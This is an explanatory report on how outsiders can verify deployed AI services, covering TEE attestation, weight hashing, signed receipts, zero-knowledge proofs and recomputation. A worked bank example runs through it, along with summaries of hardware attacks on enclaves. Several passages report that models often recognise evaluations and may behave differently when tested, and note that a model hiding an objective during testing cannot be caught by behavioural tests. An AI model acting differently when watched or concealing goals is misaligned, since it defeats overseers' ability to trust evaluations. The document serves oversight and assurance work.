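# Verifying how deployed AI systems behave: attestation, monitoring and privacy

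## The parties, the claims and the tools of proof

Most people and firms that use a large AI model never hold a copy of it. They send requests over the internet to a company that runs the model on its own machines. They rely on the company to tell them which model ran, under what instructions, and who looked at the request. The verification of deployed AI systems is the study of how someone outside the company could check what it says. It draws on cryptography, software testing, financial auditing and, more distantly, arms control.

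Verification has to cover the whole deployed system that users interact with, not just the model. That system combines the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) with a system prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation), decoding settings that govern how the model selects words, filters, routing rules that determine which model handles each request, and tools such as a database search. Changing any of the other parts can change the answers even if the weights stay the same.

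The provider is the organisation that runs the model and answers requests. A deployer is an organisation that builds the provider's model into its own service, and a verifier is anyone who checks a claim. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, adds the developer, who trains a model, and the fine-tuner, who alters it afterwards, because each party can cheat in a different way. Whoever serves a model can lie about which one it is, and a fine-tuner can undo its safety training. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count users, policymakers, investors and insurers among the people who need convincing, and think all are right to be sceptical of companies that check "their own homework".

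### A bank and its provider

A bank, for example, might put an assistant in its app to answer customers' questions about a strange card payment or the terms of a mortgage. The bank has no model of its own, so it rents one from a provider that makes four commitments. A named snapshot, meaning one fixed version of the model, will answer every request. The assistant will never reveal one customer's data to another. No employee of the provider will read the prompts. The first three commitments will still hold after upgrades.

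The bank acts as a verifier when it checks the provider's promises. It then makes much the same promises to its customers and its supervisor, who have to decide whether to believe the bank and cannot get more certainty from it than it has itself.

The second commitment has a real counterpart at Sage Group, an accounting software company. Landymore, in *Accounting Firm's AI Caught Telling Customers About Each Others' Financial Records*, relays a report from The Register, whose source said that a customer asked Sage's assistant for recent invoices and also got data from other customers' accounts. Sage took the assistant offline for several hours. It called the matter minor, said that a very small number of customers had seen unrelated business information, and denied that the assistant had exposed any invoices. The two accounts differ on what the assistant exposed, which would matter to an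 affected customer, and Sage presumably holds the logs that could settle the question.

### Why a test before release does not settle the matter

Providers test their models before release, and these tests are useful. But *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, describes several gaps between testing and use. Tests mostly run in controlled settings, which lack the variety of real use. The same input can produce different outputs on different runs. A deployed model also works with servers, tools and classifiers that a test of the model alone leaves out.

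Tests can easily miss rare failures. Suppose the bank's assistant leaks another customer's data in one conversation out of 100,000. A test of 1,000 conversations then has a 99% chance of finding no leaks. If the bank handles a million conversations a month, it should expect about ten leaks a month.

Another problem is that models can often tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), twelve models read transcripts and judged whether each came from an evaluation or from deployment. The four open-source models had AUROC scores between 0.78 and 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The leading closed models also scored well above chance.

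There is weaker evidence that models act differently because they recognise a test than that they recognise one at all. In *SayDo* (2026), which covers models that control robots in simulation, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its written reasoning raised the possibility of a test, and in 39% of the other hazardous episodes. Two more open-weight models showed the same tendency. But this is a correlation, and the episodes that look most like tests may also have the most obvious hazards. *SayDo* reports that suspecting a test had no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode, a model identified the situation as a simulated evaluation in its reasoning and noted that refusing might be the correct answer, but still poured the liquid.

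Even so, the mere possibility that a model recognizes a test can make the results unreliable. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model remarked on being tested so often that the evaluator did not trust its own results. The absence of such remarks provides little reassurance. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, compares how often the model mentions testing in evaluations and in real traffic, but acknowledges that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it.

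### Four kinds of claim

A claim can be verified only if evidence could settle it, and "our agent is safe" is too vague for that. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) lists four things that must be fixed in advance for claims about agents, meaning AI systems that act on their own, for instance by sending email: the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the obtainable records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict from those records.

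Zhao allows three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy. The claim is contradicted if there is at least one authenticated violation. It is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every action and that each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor should name the missing record. All four of the bank's commitments need this treatment, but they are claims about different things and need different evidence.

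The claim that a named snapshot answers every request is a claim of identity. It is true if the version the parties agreed on produced every answer. Proving it requires a fingerprint of the agreed version, fixed beforehand, and a link from each answer back to that fingerprint. A settings page that lists the right snapshot provides neither because, as Zhao observes, a configuration shows what a system could do, and only a record of the run shows what it did. An identity claim may also cover less than a customer assumes, since the right weights can run under a rewritten system prompt or with a filter switched off. The bank should therefore ask for the versions of the prompt and filters too.

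The claim that the assistant never reveals one customer's data to another is a negative claim about behaviour over an unlimited range of conversations. A tester can refute it in an afternoon, but supporting it is much harder. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that behavioural tests can show that a capability is present or put bounds on a measurable bias, but cannot show that a hidden objective is absent. A model that conceals the objective during testing produces the same test record as a model that never had it.

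They are concerned with catastrophic risk, and they accept that behavioural evidence is often adequate for narrower properties of moderate consequence. So it makes sense for the bank to narrow its claim. It can place a gateway between the assistant and the account database that releases only the logged-in customer's records and records every retrieval in a log the assistant cannot touch. The log is then enough to determine whether the assistant ever obtained another customer's records from that database. Whether a reply revealed a customer's affairs in different words depends on what the reply means, and according to Zhao, such records cannot decide rules of that sort.

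A promise that nobody at the provider reads the prompts is about how the provider handles data, and the model's answers don't show whether the provider keeps that promise. The provider could run the promised model, and the model could behave as it should, while an engineer reads the day's conversations. Checking the promise requires evidence from outside the model about who holds the decryption keys, what the software can send out, and who can open the stored files. An empty access log proves little if the people whose access it records can edit it.

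Handling also covers more than storage. Under a contract term known as zero data retention (ZDR), the provider keeps no prompts or answers once it has processed a request. Someone could still read a prompt during processing, though, while a prompt stored for a month may go unread. The handling promise also conflicts with the behaviour promise, since looking at conversations is the obvious way to find leaks. Practitioners at NIST's workshops asked Rao and colleagues how anyone could review system logs for reliability while preserving privacy.

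Continuity is the promise that all this will survive upgrades. It covers versions that nobody has built yet, so no evidence available today can establish it. Brundage and colleagues note that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to state their assumptions and to lapse automatically when an assumption fails. Under that approach, much of the bank's evidence expires with the snapshot. The continuity promise then becomes a promise to follow a procedure, in which the provider announces a change, someone repeats the checks, and the old version stays in use until the new one passes. If the contract names an alias, which points to whichever version is current, the model can change overnight without breaching the contract's wording.

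### The tools

Ansari distinguishes monitoring, which produces evidence about what a system is doing, from verification, which gives assurance that the evidence is true. Verification relies mostly on a few tools, several of them much older than language models.

A *cryptographic hash function* turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called its digest. According to NIST's glossary entry *Cryptographic hash function*, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a digest chosen in advance, or two different inputs that share a digest. The provider can therefore write the digest of the snapshot's weights into the bank's contract, and if another file is substituted, its digest will not match. But someone with access to the file still has to compute the digest, and the bank has to believe that person.

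With a *digital signature*, the signer signs a message using a secret key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check who signed it and that nobody has altered it since. If the provider signs every answer together with the snapshot's name and the time, it cannot later deny having made that statement to the bank. The statement may still be false, and a signature does not reveal whether the signer left out other records, which is the problem of completeness.

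A *hash commitment* lets someone fix a choice now and reveal it later. They publish the digest of a document combined with a secret random number, then later disclose both so that anyone can recompute the digest. If the random number were left out, an outsider could hash likely documents until one matched. The bank's auditor could commit in this way to 500 leak tests for the next upgrade. This keeps the provider from preparing for the questions in advance and the auditor from swapping them once the results are in.

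A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a reader check that a computation was carried out correctly without repeating the work or seeing the secret inputs. This definition is close to the one in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). The provider could keep its weights secret, publish a hash commitment to them, and attach to each answer a proof that those weights produced it. For now this is mostly a prospect. Ansari found no such product at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google's Vertex AI and placed the technique in a category that needs roughly five to ten years of research.

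A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter. Through *attestation*, the hardware can also sign evidence of which software started inside, so that a remote customer can check it. The bank's prompts could travel encrypted and be decrypted only inside the TEE, out of reach of an engineer with full control of the server. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* that isolation alone does not stop the software inside from sending data out, so the bank also needs to know what that software does.

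A *transparency log* is an append-only record that outsiders can read and check for alterations. Websites' security certificates already have such logs, under the Internet Engineering Task Force standard *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*. The entries sit in a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes whose top hash depends on everything below it. This lets a reader check efficiently that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries. If the provider must log each version before it goes live, the bank can see that a new one started on Thursday night, and the provider cannot erase the entry without being detected.

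The log's weakness is a *split view*, in which the provider keeps two logs and shows one to the bank and the other to the banking supervisor. Each log would look flawless on its own, but the bank and the supervisor can expose the split by comparing top digests. Shiina and colleagues explain that putting the log inside a TEE does not by itself prevent this, because two log services can both run the approved software and pass attestation while the user inspects the wrong one.

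### Whom the evidence has to convince

How many of these tools the bank needs depends on what it suspects. If it trusts the provider to be honest but worries about mistakes, such as a misrouted request or a forgotten filter, then signed statements, test reports and a few interviews help a lot. If it thinks the provider might deceive it, it has to discount any evidence the provider could have staged, including the provider's own logs, even if they are properly signed.

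Brundage and colleagues turn this difference into a scale of four assurance levels. At the lowest, an outside team typically spends a few weeks with a system and largely accepts the company's statements without checking them. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate the price of such an audit at $300,000 to $600,000, and say it cannot detect intentional concealment. The highest level should be reliable even when a well-resourced company takes every chance to cheat. It requires continuous checks of hardware and records, several independent audit teams and unannounced inspections, and its proposed uses include verifying an agreement between the United States and China. Nobody can yet provide this level of assurance, and the January 2026 estimate for when it could be achieved was possibly late 2027, given significant investment soon.

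Shiina and colleagues describe a provider that falls between the trusted one and the suspected one. It takes whatever it can without being detected, but avoids any trick its users could detect, because exposure would lose it their trust. A design can deter such a provider by making cheating detectable, without having to prevent it. This model is probably the best description of an ordinary commercial provider with a bank as a client. Deterrence fails if the bank never reads the log, or if the data is worth more to the provider than the bank's business.

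A suspicious verifier also has to consider whom each tool requires it to trust. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares several tools on this point. TEEs are fast but require trust in the hardware maker and the implementation. Having several providers run the same computation and settle disputes works if at least one of them is honest. Statistical fingerprints of a model take little computation but give no cryptographic guarantee. Zero-knowledge proofs require no trust in hardware, but the amount of computation they need is an obstacle to using them.

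A supervisor who distrusts the chip maker therefore gains little from a TEE that fully satisfies the bank. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for overseeing models in use, including verification, monitoring and enforcement, and found that fifteen already rest on commercial technology. But those fifteen are ready only if whoever serves the model cooperates. None of the twenty was adequate against a state that serves the model itself and has the means to cheat.

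## Proving which software and model are running

If the provider runs its software in a TEE, the bank can use remote attestation to check that software before sending any prompts. The chip signs the evidence for this check with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, runs models inside TEEs in a service called Model Vault Encrypted. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* gives the attestation steps for that service.

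### From start-up to the first prompt

The process begins when the provider's machine starts. The TEE here is a confidential virtual machine, a whole guest operating system whose memory the processor encrypts, joined to a graphics processor (GPU) with a confidential mode of its own. As each layer of software loads, the platform hashes it and folds the digest into a register:

new value = H(old value ‖ digest of the next layer)

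H is a hash function and ‖ joins two strings. Running software can add to such a register but cannot return it to an earlier value, so a malicious program that loads late cannot erase the record of what loaded before it. Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* lists five registers for TDX, Intel's version of the technology. Together they cover the virtual machine's firmware, the kernel and its start-up settings, the rest of the operating system, and the inference software that runs the model.

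Next, a small program on the bank's side, called the proxy, challenges the TEE by sending it a nonce, a random number that the proxy has never used before. The TEE returns a signed report containing both the nonce and the measurements. A provider that changed its software yesterday can't replay last week's report, because that report contains the wrong nonce.

Cohere's service works this way on AMD processors. On Intel processors, an Intel service runs the challenge and issues a signed token that lasts a few minutes, and the bank's proxy checks the token. The bank then relies on Intel both for the chip and for examining the evidence. The signing key on Intel machines belongs to what Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* calls a "quoting enclave", a protected component used here only to sign reports.

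The GPU has to produce evidence too. Otherwise prompts could pass from a protected processor to a GPU whose memory the operator can read. NVIDIA's attestation service compares the GPU's firmware and driver with reference values that NVIDIA has signed. The evidence also shows whether debugging is off and confidential mode is on. The proxy then compares all the measurements with a policy, a list of the values the bank will accept.

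The provider could still pass these checks by running a single genuine TEE and forwarding its evidence from an ordinary server that keeps every prompt. To prevent this, the TEE generates a pair of encryption keys when it starts, keeps the private key in protected memory and puts the public key in the signed report. The proxy encrypts the bank's prompt with that public key, so the ordinary server can forward the prompt but cannot read it.

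A large service needs many machines that can decrypt data, so the last step is to decide which machines get keys. According to Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted*, environments share their keys only with others that pass attestation. Attestation can also protect the model's owner. In a reference design from NVIDIA, the model arrives at the customer's machines encrypted. In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the owner sets the approved measurements and the policy for the model's key, so a customer can run the model without getting an unencrypted copy of the weights.

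If any check fails, Cohere's proxy refuses to connect. The service also shows customers a green shield in a web app, but Cohere warns that nothing ties the shield to the customer's actual connection. The bank should therefore rely on the proxy rather than the shield.

### Getting the weights into the measurement

A model's weights can take up hundreds of gigabytes, and the machine usually reads them from disk after start-up. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells inference in TEEs, points out that basic attestation therefore doesn't cover them. The provider could start the approved software, pass every check, and then load a cheaper model or a compressed copy of the right one without changing the signed report. A fresh nonce doesn't help, because it shows that the signature is new but not the measurement, which was taken at start-up.

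Tinfoil addresses this by measuring a hash of the weights together with the code that enforces it. Its tool cuts the weights into 4-kilobyte blocks, hashes each one and builds a Merkle tree over the hashes. The 32-byte top hash goes into the kernel's start-up settings, which the hardware does measure. Whenever the inference software reads a block of weights, a standard Linux component called dm-verity hashes the block and checks the result against the tree, up to the top hash. If the hashes don't match, the read fails.

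The tree adds about 0.8% to the size of the files, because each 4-kilobyte block needs one 32-byte hash. Loading the weights from a fast disk took about 80% longer in Tinfoil's tests, but a server typically does this once, when it starts, and the model runs at full speed after that.

Checking every read is safer than checking a signature once. The disk lies outside the TEE's protection, so a malicious operator could replace a file after the software verifies it but before the software loads it.

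With an open model, the bank can download the published files, run the tool and compare the top hash with the one in the report. It can't do this if the provider keeps its weights secret. A constant top hash then proves that the weights haven't changed, but not what they are or how the provider trained them. That may be enough for the bank's first commitment if the bank tested the model under that hash and wrote the hash into the contract.

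Cohere states that any change of model changes the measurements, but its field-by-field guide to the registers mentions the inference software and its configuration without listing the weights separately. A customer should ask Cohere which register covers the weights, and how.

### What a matching measurement is worth

A match shows that the machine started software on the approved list, but not that the software should be on it. An inference server that copies every prompt to an engineer would pass attestation if its digest were on the list. Shiina and colleagues' design therefore relies on users reviewing the code themselves or on an audit by a third party they trust.

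Whoever reviews the source code then has to connect it to the digest in the report. Compiling the same source twice often gives slightly different files, for instance because the compiler inserts the time. A *reproducible build* removes such differences, so anyone can compile the reviewed source and check that the result has the approved measurement. Cohere says the code it writes for its encrypted service is open and reproducibly built.

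Even with reproducible builds, a provider can show reviewers one version and run another for a single customer. Publishing measurements makes this easier to detect. If the bank's proxy accepts only measurements in a public transparency log, a special version for the bank has to appear in the log, though someone still has to check the entries to find it. Cohere signs each release of its AMD policy and records it in Rekor, a public log of software signatures.

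Outside review of a large system is rarely complete. NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, reviewed Google's Private AI Compute with documentation and support from Google's engineers, but still reported limited coverage of several components, including part of the attestation and encryption between servers. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper about an open system for confidential inference, argues that Google's privacy assurances for the service are hard to verify because its code is closed and outsiders have no binary to inspect. Customers of Google's service have to rely mainly on Google and on the reviewers it gives access to.

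Even when a provider publishes its own code, some layers of the system remain closed to outside inspection. CENSUS, another security firm, tested attestation on NVIDIA H100 GPUs in Google's cloud. The main steps worked as expected, but outsiders could not verify some of the firmware that the rest of the chain depends on, and the signing arrangements concentrated trust in the vendors. Cohere's *Security Model* acknowledges that Cohere's service also relies on closed firmware. Attestation can show that such firmware is genuine and identify its version, but customers cannot audit its code.

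### Apple, Microsoft and Cohere

Apple launched Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 to handle requests too demanding for a phone, using its own chips in its own data centres. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* presented the system as a way to extend a phone's security to the cloud. In a passage quoted by ComputerBase, Apple explained that a user's device encrypts its request only to servers whose measurements match a release in a public log. Because the phone does the verifying, users benefit from attestation without having to know about it.

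In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud. MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) reported the announcement on 8 June. New workloads run there on Intel processors with TDX and on GPUs that NVIDIA identifies as Blackwell, while the servers with Apple's chips stay in use. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* promises that Apple will keep control of the software, publish every binary and let researchers examine live machines in a research mode. Some protections were missing at the start, and Apple said it would add them gradually during a summer preview and update its security guide later in the year.

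*Azure AI Confidential Inferencing* (Russinovich, 2024) describes a similar design, which Microsoft announced that year. An agent inside the virtual machine enforces a policy on which software containers may start, and an append-only ledger records their hashes. Prompts stay encrypted as they pass through the servers that handle logins, load balancing and billing. Two years later the service was still in preview, according to *Attested, Transparent, Sovereign* (Russinovich, 2026), although Azure had made many other confidential services generally available. The service runs Whisper, a speech recognition model, so it could transcribe the bank's phone calls but not answer its customers.

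Cohere's encrypted service is closer to what the bank wants, but it is in beta. It offers open models from Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Alibaba and Mistral on H100 GPUs. Cohere supplies an attestation certificate with each response, a step towards the receipts for individual answers that a later check would need. It can still see when requests arrive, how large they are and which model they are for.

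### What it costs in speed

Providers will be reluctant to offer TEEs if encryption takes up much of their capacity. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same machine with protection on and off. Protection reduced throughput by about 1 to 3% with well-configured software and by 30 to 40% with standard software as shipped. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which has an interest in a low figure, but they also published the higher figure and its cause.

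With protection on, calculation inside the GPU runs at almost full speed. The delay comes from encrypted communication, especially the commands the processor sends to the GPU. Each command took 15.7 microseconds with protection and 3.45 without. In a synthetic test, one step of text generation needed about 181 commands. When the processor sent them one by one, the step took 2.41 times as long with protection as without. When it recorded the whole sequence in advance and sent it as a unit, the step took only 1.04 times as long. Traffic between GPUs adds a delay that this fix doesn't remove, and training on eight GPUs ran 10 to 13% slower.

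Results on the older H100 are less encouraging. Wang, Waqas and Smith of Mozilla's Anonym measured the slowdown in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026). With protection on, a small model's output fell from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens (pieces of words) a second, a drop of 15%, and a larger model's fell by 17.5%. The paper reports these gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the lower, protected figure. Users waited 22 to 28% longer for the first token, and the larger model reached its maximum load earlier. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15 to 25% more capacity as a first estimate.

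But Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a penalty of only 4 to 8% on the same type of GPU, and it shrank as the machine handled more requests at once and longer inputs. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same pattern on the H200. The software and the load therefore seem to matter at least as much as the chip, so the bank should ask for measurements on traffic like its own. It should also ask which protections were on during the tests. Wang and colleagues ran theirs with Secure Boot switched off, and Asad and Grunseid measured neither the time attestation takes nor whether the protection works.

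### When the hardware fails

Attestation depends on the processor keeping the contents of protected memory and the key that signs reports secret. In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could obtain both.

Intel acknowledges that two of these attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, could expose data and attestation keys in SGX, an older Intel TEE. OffSeq says the equipment for Battering RAM costs about $50. A third attack, TEE.fail, became public in October 2025 and affects newer servers, including those that use Intel's TDX or AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the equipment for TEE.fail cost under $1,000 and that there was no evidence anyone had used the attack outside research. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) says the attacker must also control the machine's operating system, though a dishonest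 operator already controls it.

A stolen signing key is the more serious failure for a verifier. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a research forum, describes how the TEE.fail researchers forged an Intel report that passed at the highest trust level even though its measurements were nonsensical. SecurityWeek reported that stolen attestation keys could also undermine NVIDIA's confidential computing. A provider with such a key could send the bank a report naming the right snapshot while an unprotected server read the prompts and answered them with a different one.

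Both chipmakers replied that they had never promised to stop physical attacks of this type. Intel (2025) kept them out of scope. AMD did the same in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and announced no plans for mitigations. AMD sometimes does more than its policy requires. For example, its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes from December 2025 for another physical attack, though that attack was also out of scope.

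The chipmakers' position is reasonable for a customer who trusts the data centre's guards and worries about remote intruders. It's a poor fit for a promise that the operator can't read the prompts, because the operator controls the building. The bank should ask who owns the machines. If the provider rents them from a cloud company, an engineer at the provider who wanted to read the prompts would need help from someone at the cloud company to get physical access to the hardware. If the provider owns the data centre, the bank is relying on hardware controlled by the company it wants to check.

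Some attacks need no physical access. Tom's Hardware reported one called Fabricked, which let a malicious cloud host read and change protected memory on AMD servers and forge attestation reports, all of which the technology is meant to prevent. It worked every time in the researchers' tests. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to a different finding, that a host could infer sensitive data by watching how protected software uses shared parts of the chip. Intel says software can prevent this by following Intel's guidance, so the people who write the inference code have to do that.

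Chipmakers patch many flaws of this kind. For example, AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* describes a fault that a malicious host could exploit, and AMD released mitigations for it. A patch protects the bank only if the provider installs it. Attestation reports include the firmware's security version, so the bank can require a minimum version. On Intel machines, Cohere treats outdated firmware as a warning, not a failure, and a bank could reasonably be stricter.

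Apple has tried to depend less on any one chip. It keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in PCC to make supply-chain tampering harder. For components that could leak user data, its attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so a stolen key from one vendor should not be enough to defeat it. Apple also says it doesn't rely on confidential computing alone to stop privileged attackers. These measures are probably the best available defense against the attacks of 2025, but few providers have Apple's control over both the user's device and the server's software.

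### A genuine attestation that misses the change

Suppose that the hardware is secure, reviewers have approved the code, and the hash of the weights matches the one in the bank's contract. The inference software reads its system prompt from a settings database at the start of each conversation. On Thursday evening, an employee of the provider deletes the line restricting the assistant to discussing the logged-in customer's accounts. Friday's attestation is genuine and accurate, and its measurements are identical to Wednesday's, but the assistant now behaves differently.

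The prompt wasn't measured because it was loaded after start-up, which can also happen with weights. As with weights, the provider can fix this by putting a hash of the prompt into the measured settings and having the measured code reject any other prompt. Each edit to the prompt then produces a new measurement that the provider has to publish and the bank has to approve, which is a nuisance if the provider edits the prompt every week.

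A provider might prefer code that accepts any prompt the provider has signed. But attestation would then prove only that the provider approved the prompt, which isn't in doubt. It would be better for the measured code to record each new prompt in a transparency log before using it. This wouldn't prevent the provider from changing the prompt, but customers could see the change afterwards.

Filters raise a further difficulty because they need the conversation in plaintext. Many services could run a filter on a separate server between the user and the model, but if the bank encrypts its prompts to a key inside the TEE, that server receives only ciphertext. The provider then has to move the filter inside the TEE or decrypt the prompts earlier. If it decrypts them earlier, attestation of the model's machine no longer shows that the prompts stay private. Even inside the TEE, the filter's block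 lists and thresholds may load after its code, so the provider could effectively disable the filter without changing a measurement.

Routing can cause a similar gap. If the bank's policy approves several models, a successful attestation may show only that one of them is running. The bank's proxy should check that the attestation contains the measurement of the snapshot it requested.

The bank can avoid some of these problems by writing the system prompt itself, sending it encrypted with every request so that nobody on the way can change it, and filtering the answers on its own servers. It then needs no evidence from the provider about the prompt or the filter. This doesn't help the bank's customers, because the answers they get depend on the bank's prompt and filter, which the provider's attestation doesn't cover.

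## Proving that an answer came from the promised model

Attestation can show the bank what software a machine started. The bank still has to connect a particular answer to that machine, or find another way to tell which model wrote it. It wants to rule out *silent substitution*, in which a different model answers under the promised name and nobody tells the customer. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists possible substitutes: a smaller model from the same family, a model from another family, a fine-tuned variant or a quantised copy. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, which makes the model cheaper to run and changes its answers slightly.

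A provider that swaps the promised model usually does so to save money, but it may also reroute requests because the model is overloaded. Sometimes the deviation is unintentional, so a customer who finds one hasn't necessarily found fraud. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that for weeks stopped its service from choosing the most likely tokens, so some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. The paper also cites tests of companies that serve Kimi K2, an open model. On a coarse measure of how the model calls tools, some of these companies' versions were only 61 to 72% similar to a reference version.

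### Signed receipts

The remedy closest to attestation is a receipt, in which the software inside the TEE signs a statement linking each answer to a model. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a common format for these receipts. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and not a standard. The latest version is dated 5 July 2026 and expires on 6 January 2027. Tsyrulnikov, who works at Cyntrisec, has filed a patent disclosure about the draft with the IETF.

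A receipt contains hashes of the model's files, the request, the response and the machine's attestation document, along with the measurements, the time and a unique number. The customer can also supply a nonce. To use a receipt, the bank would check the signature, then hash its own copies of the request and response and compare the results with the hashes in the receipt. It would also compare the receipt's model hash with the one in its contract. It would then obtain the attestation document, verify it with the chip vendor's certificates, and confirm that it covers the signing key and contains the same measurements as the receipt. If the bank skips this last step, it has a signed log entry but no evidence that a TEE was involved.

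Receipts add almost no computation or data. In the March version of the draft, Tsyrulnikov estimated about 37 microseconds of cryptography per answer on one cloud server, and the sample receipt was 599 bytes long. The main burdens are running the model inside a TEE and reviewing the code.

That review matters because the software computes the hashes itself. A program written to deceive could put the promised model's hash on an answer from a cheaper model, and the signature would still be valid. Even a program written in good faith might hash the full-precision files and then quantise the weights as it loads them. Tsyrulnikov acknowledges that the hash identifies the files, not the exact computation. The format also covers only the processor's TEE, so the bank has to check the GPU's evidence separately.

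Receipts also cannot show that none are missing. The bank would notice if one of its own answers came without a receipt, but a supervisor who sees only the receipts the provider hands over would not know about any others. Sharing receipts also creates a privacy risk, because outsiders can work out a short message, such as a yes or no, from its hash by guessing.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would tie each answer to the provider's hash commitment without requiring the bank to trust the chip or the provider's software. To produce one, the provider expresses the model's calculation as a set of equations and proves that the committed weights satisfy them. The bank can check the proof using only the commitment, the question and the answer. If every answer has a proof, the bank doesn't have to pick a sample or worry that the provider will recognise its tests.

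The obstacle is the time it takes to produce a proof. Karvonen and colleagues report that a 2024 system called zkLLM took 986 seconds to commit to a model with 13 billion weights and 803 seconds to prove one pass through it. A more general tool from 2025 needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights. A model normally makes one pass per token. They cite an estimate that zkLLM would need about 18 days of proving and 23 days of commitment for a 2,000-token answer.

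That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the provider shouldn't have to commit to the same weights again for every token, and a single pass over a finished answer can cover all its tokens. But even 803 seconds is far too long for a customer waiting in a banking app, and the bank's model may well be much larger than 13 billion weights.

The technique has improved a lot. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) mentions a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by MobileNet, a small image-recognition network. If progress continues, proofs might first become useful in disputes. For example, a bank sued over one piece of mortgage advice could wait a few days to find out which model gave it. Under zero data retention, the bank would have to supply the conversation, because the provider would no longer have it.

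A proof covers only what is in the equations. If they leave out the system prompt or the filter, the provider can change either one without invalidating the proof. As with a hash of secret weights, the bank must also have tested the same model that the provider committed to. The provider still sees the prompts, since it has to process them.

### Why the same weights can give different answers

Receipts and proofs follow the calculation, but the remaining two remedies compare answers, so they have to allow for differences between answers from the same model. Some differences are deliberate because most services choose each token partly at random. But answers can differ even with greedy decoding, where the software always takes the most likely token. Karvonen and colleagues cite a study in which one prompt, run 1,000 times through Qwen-3-235B with greedy decoding, produced 80 different outputs.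 Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to commercial services and to their own copies of two small models, also with greedy decoding, and the outputs never matched exactly.

The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. On a GPU, the order of additions can depend on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. Some models also send each token to a few specialised parts of the network, and other customers' requests can affect which parts are available.

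These errors are tiny and usually change nothing. But when two tokens are almost tied, rounding can decide which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different word. If the hardware and inference software stay fixed, special software can remove most of this variation, and a checker can then test for equality. Real services often mix several types of GPU, so a checker usually has to tolerate some differences.

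### Recomputing a sample of answers

A checker who holds the weights can test an answer by running the model again. The checker also needs suitable hardware, the full input (including any system prompt), the decoding settings and the seed (the number from which the software generated its random choices).

The checker feeds the original question and answer to the model and finds which token the model would have chosen at each position, given the text before it. It doesn't generate a new answer, because one different word could change everything after it. The model processes all the positions in a single pass, which is often three to five times faster than generating the text.

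In Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, the checker uses the shared seed to reproduce the random part of each choice. Many inference programs pick the token i with the highest value of

z_i = ℓ_i + T · g_i

Here ℓ_i is the model's score for the token, T is the temperature (a setting that controls how random the answers are), and g_i is noise generated from the seed. The checker calculates the same values and measures how far the provider's token falls short of the best one:

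δ = z_best − z_provider

If both sides choose the same token, the score gap δ is zero. If the checker's best token scores 12.31 and the provider's token scores 12.29, δ is 0.02, which rounding could easily explain. A gap of 4 would be very hard to explain by rounding. The method caps extreme gaps, averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold. The checker sets that threshold beforehand by running the agreed model on trusted machines, ideally on every type of hardware the provider may use.

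More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. The method distinguished a model quantised to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens, with an AUROC above 0.999. With Llama 3.1 8B, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect smaller changes, such as a temperature of 1.1 instead of the agreed 1.0. The same temperature change was harder to detect in Qwen3-30B-A3B when the honest runs came from two types of GPU, because those runs differed more from one another. A provider that wants close checks should therefore disclose its hardware.

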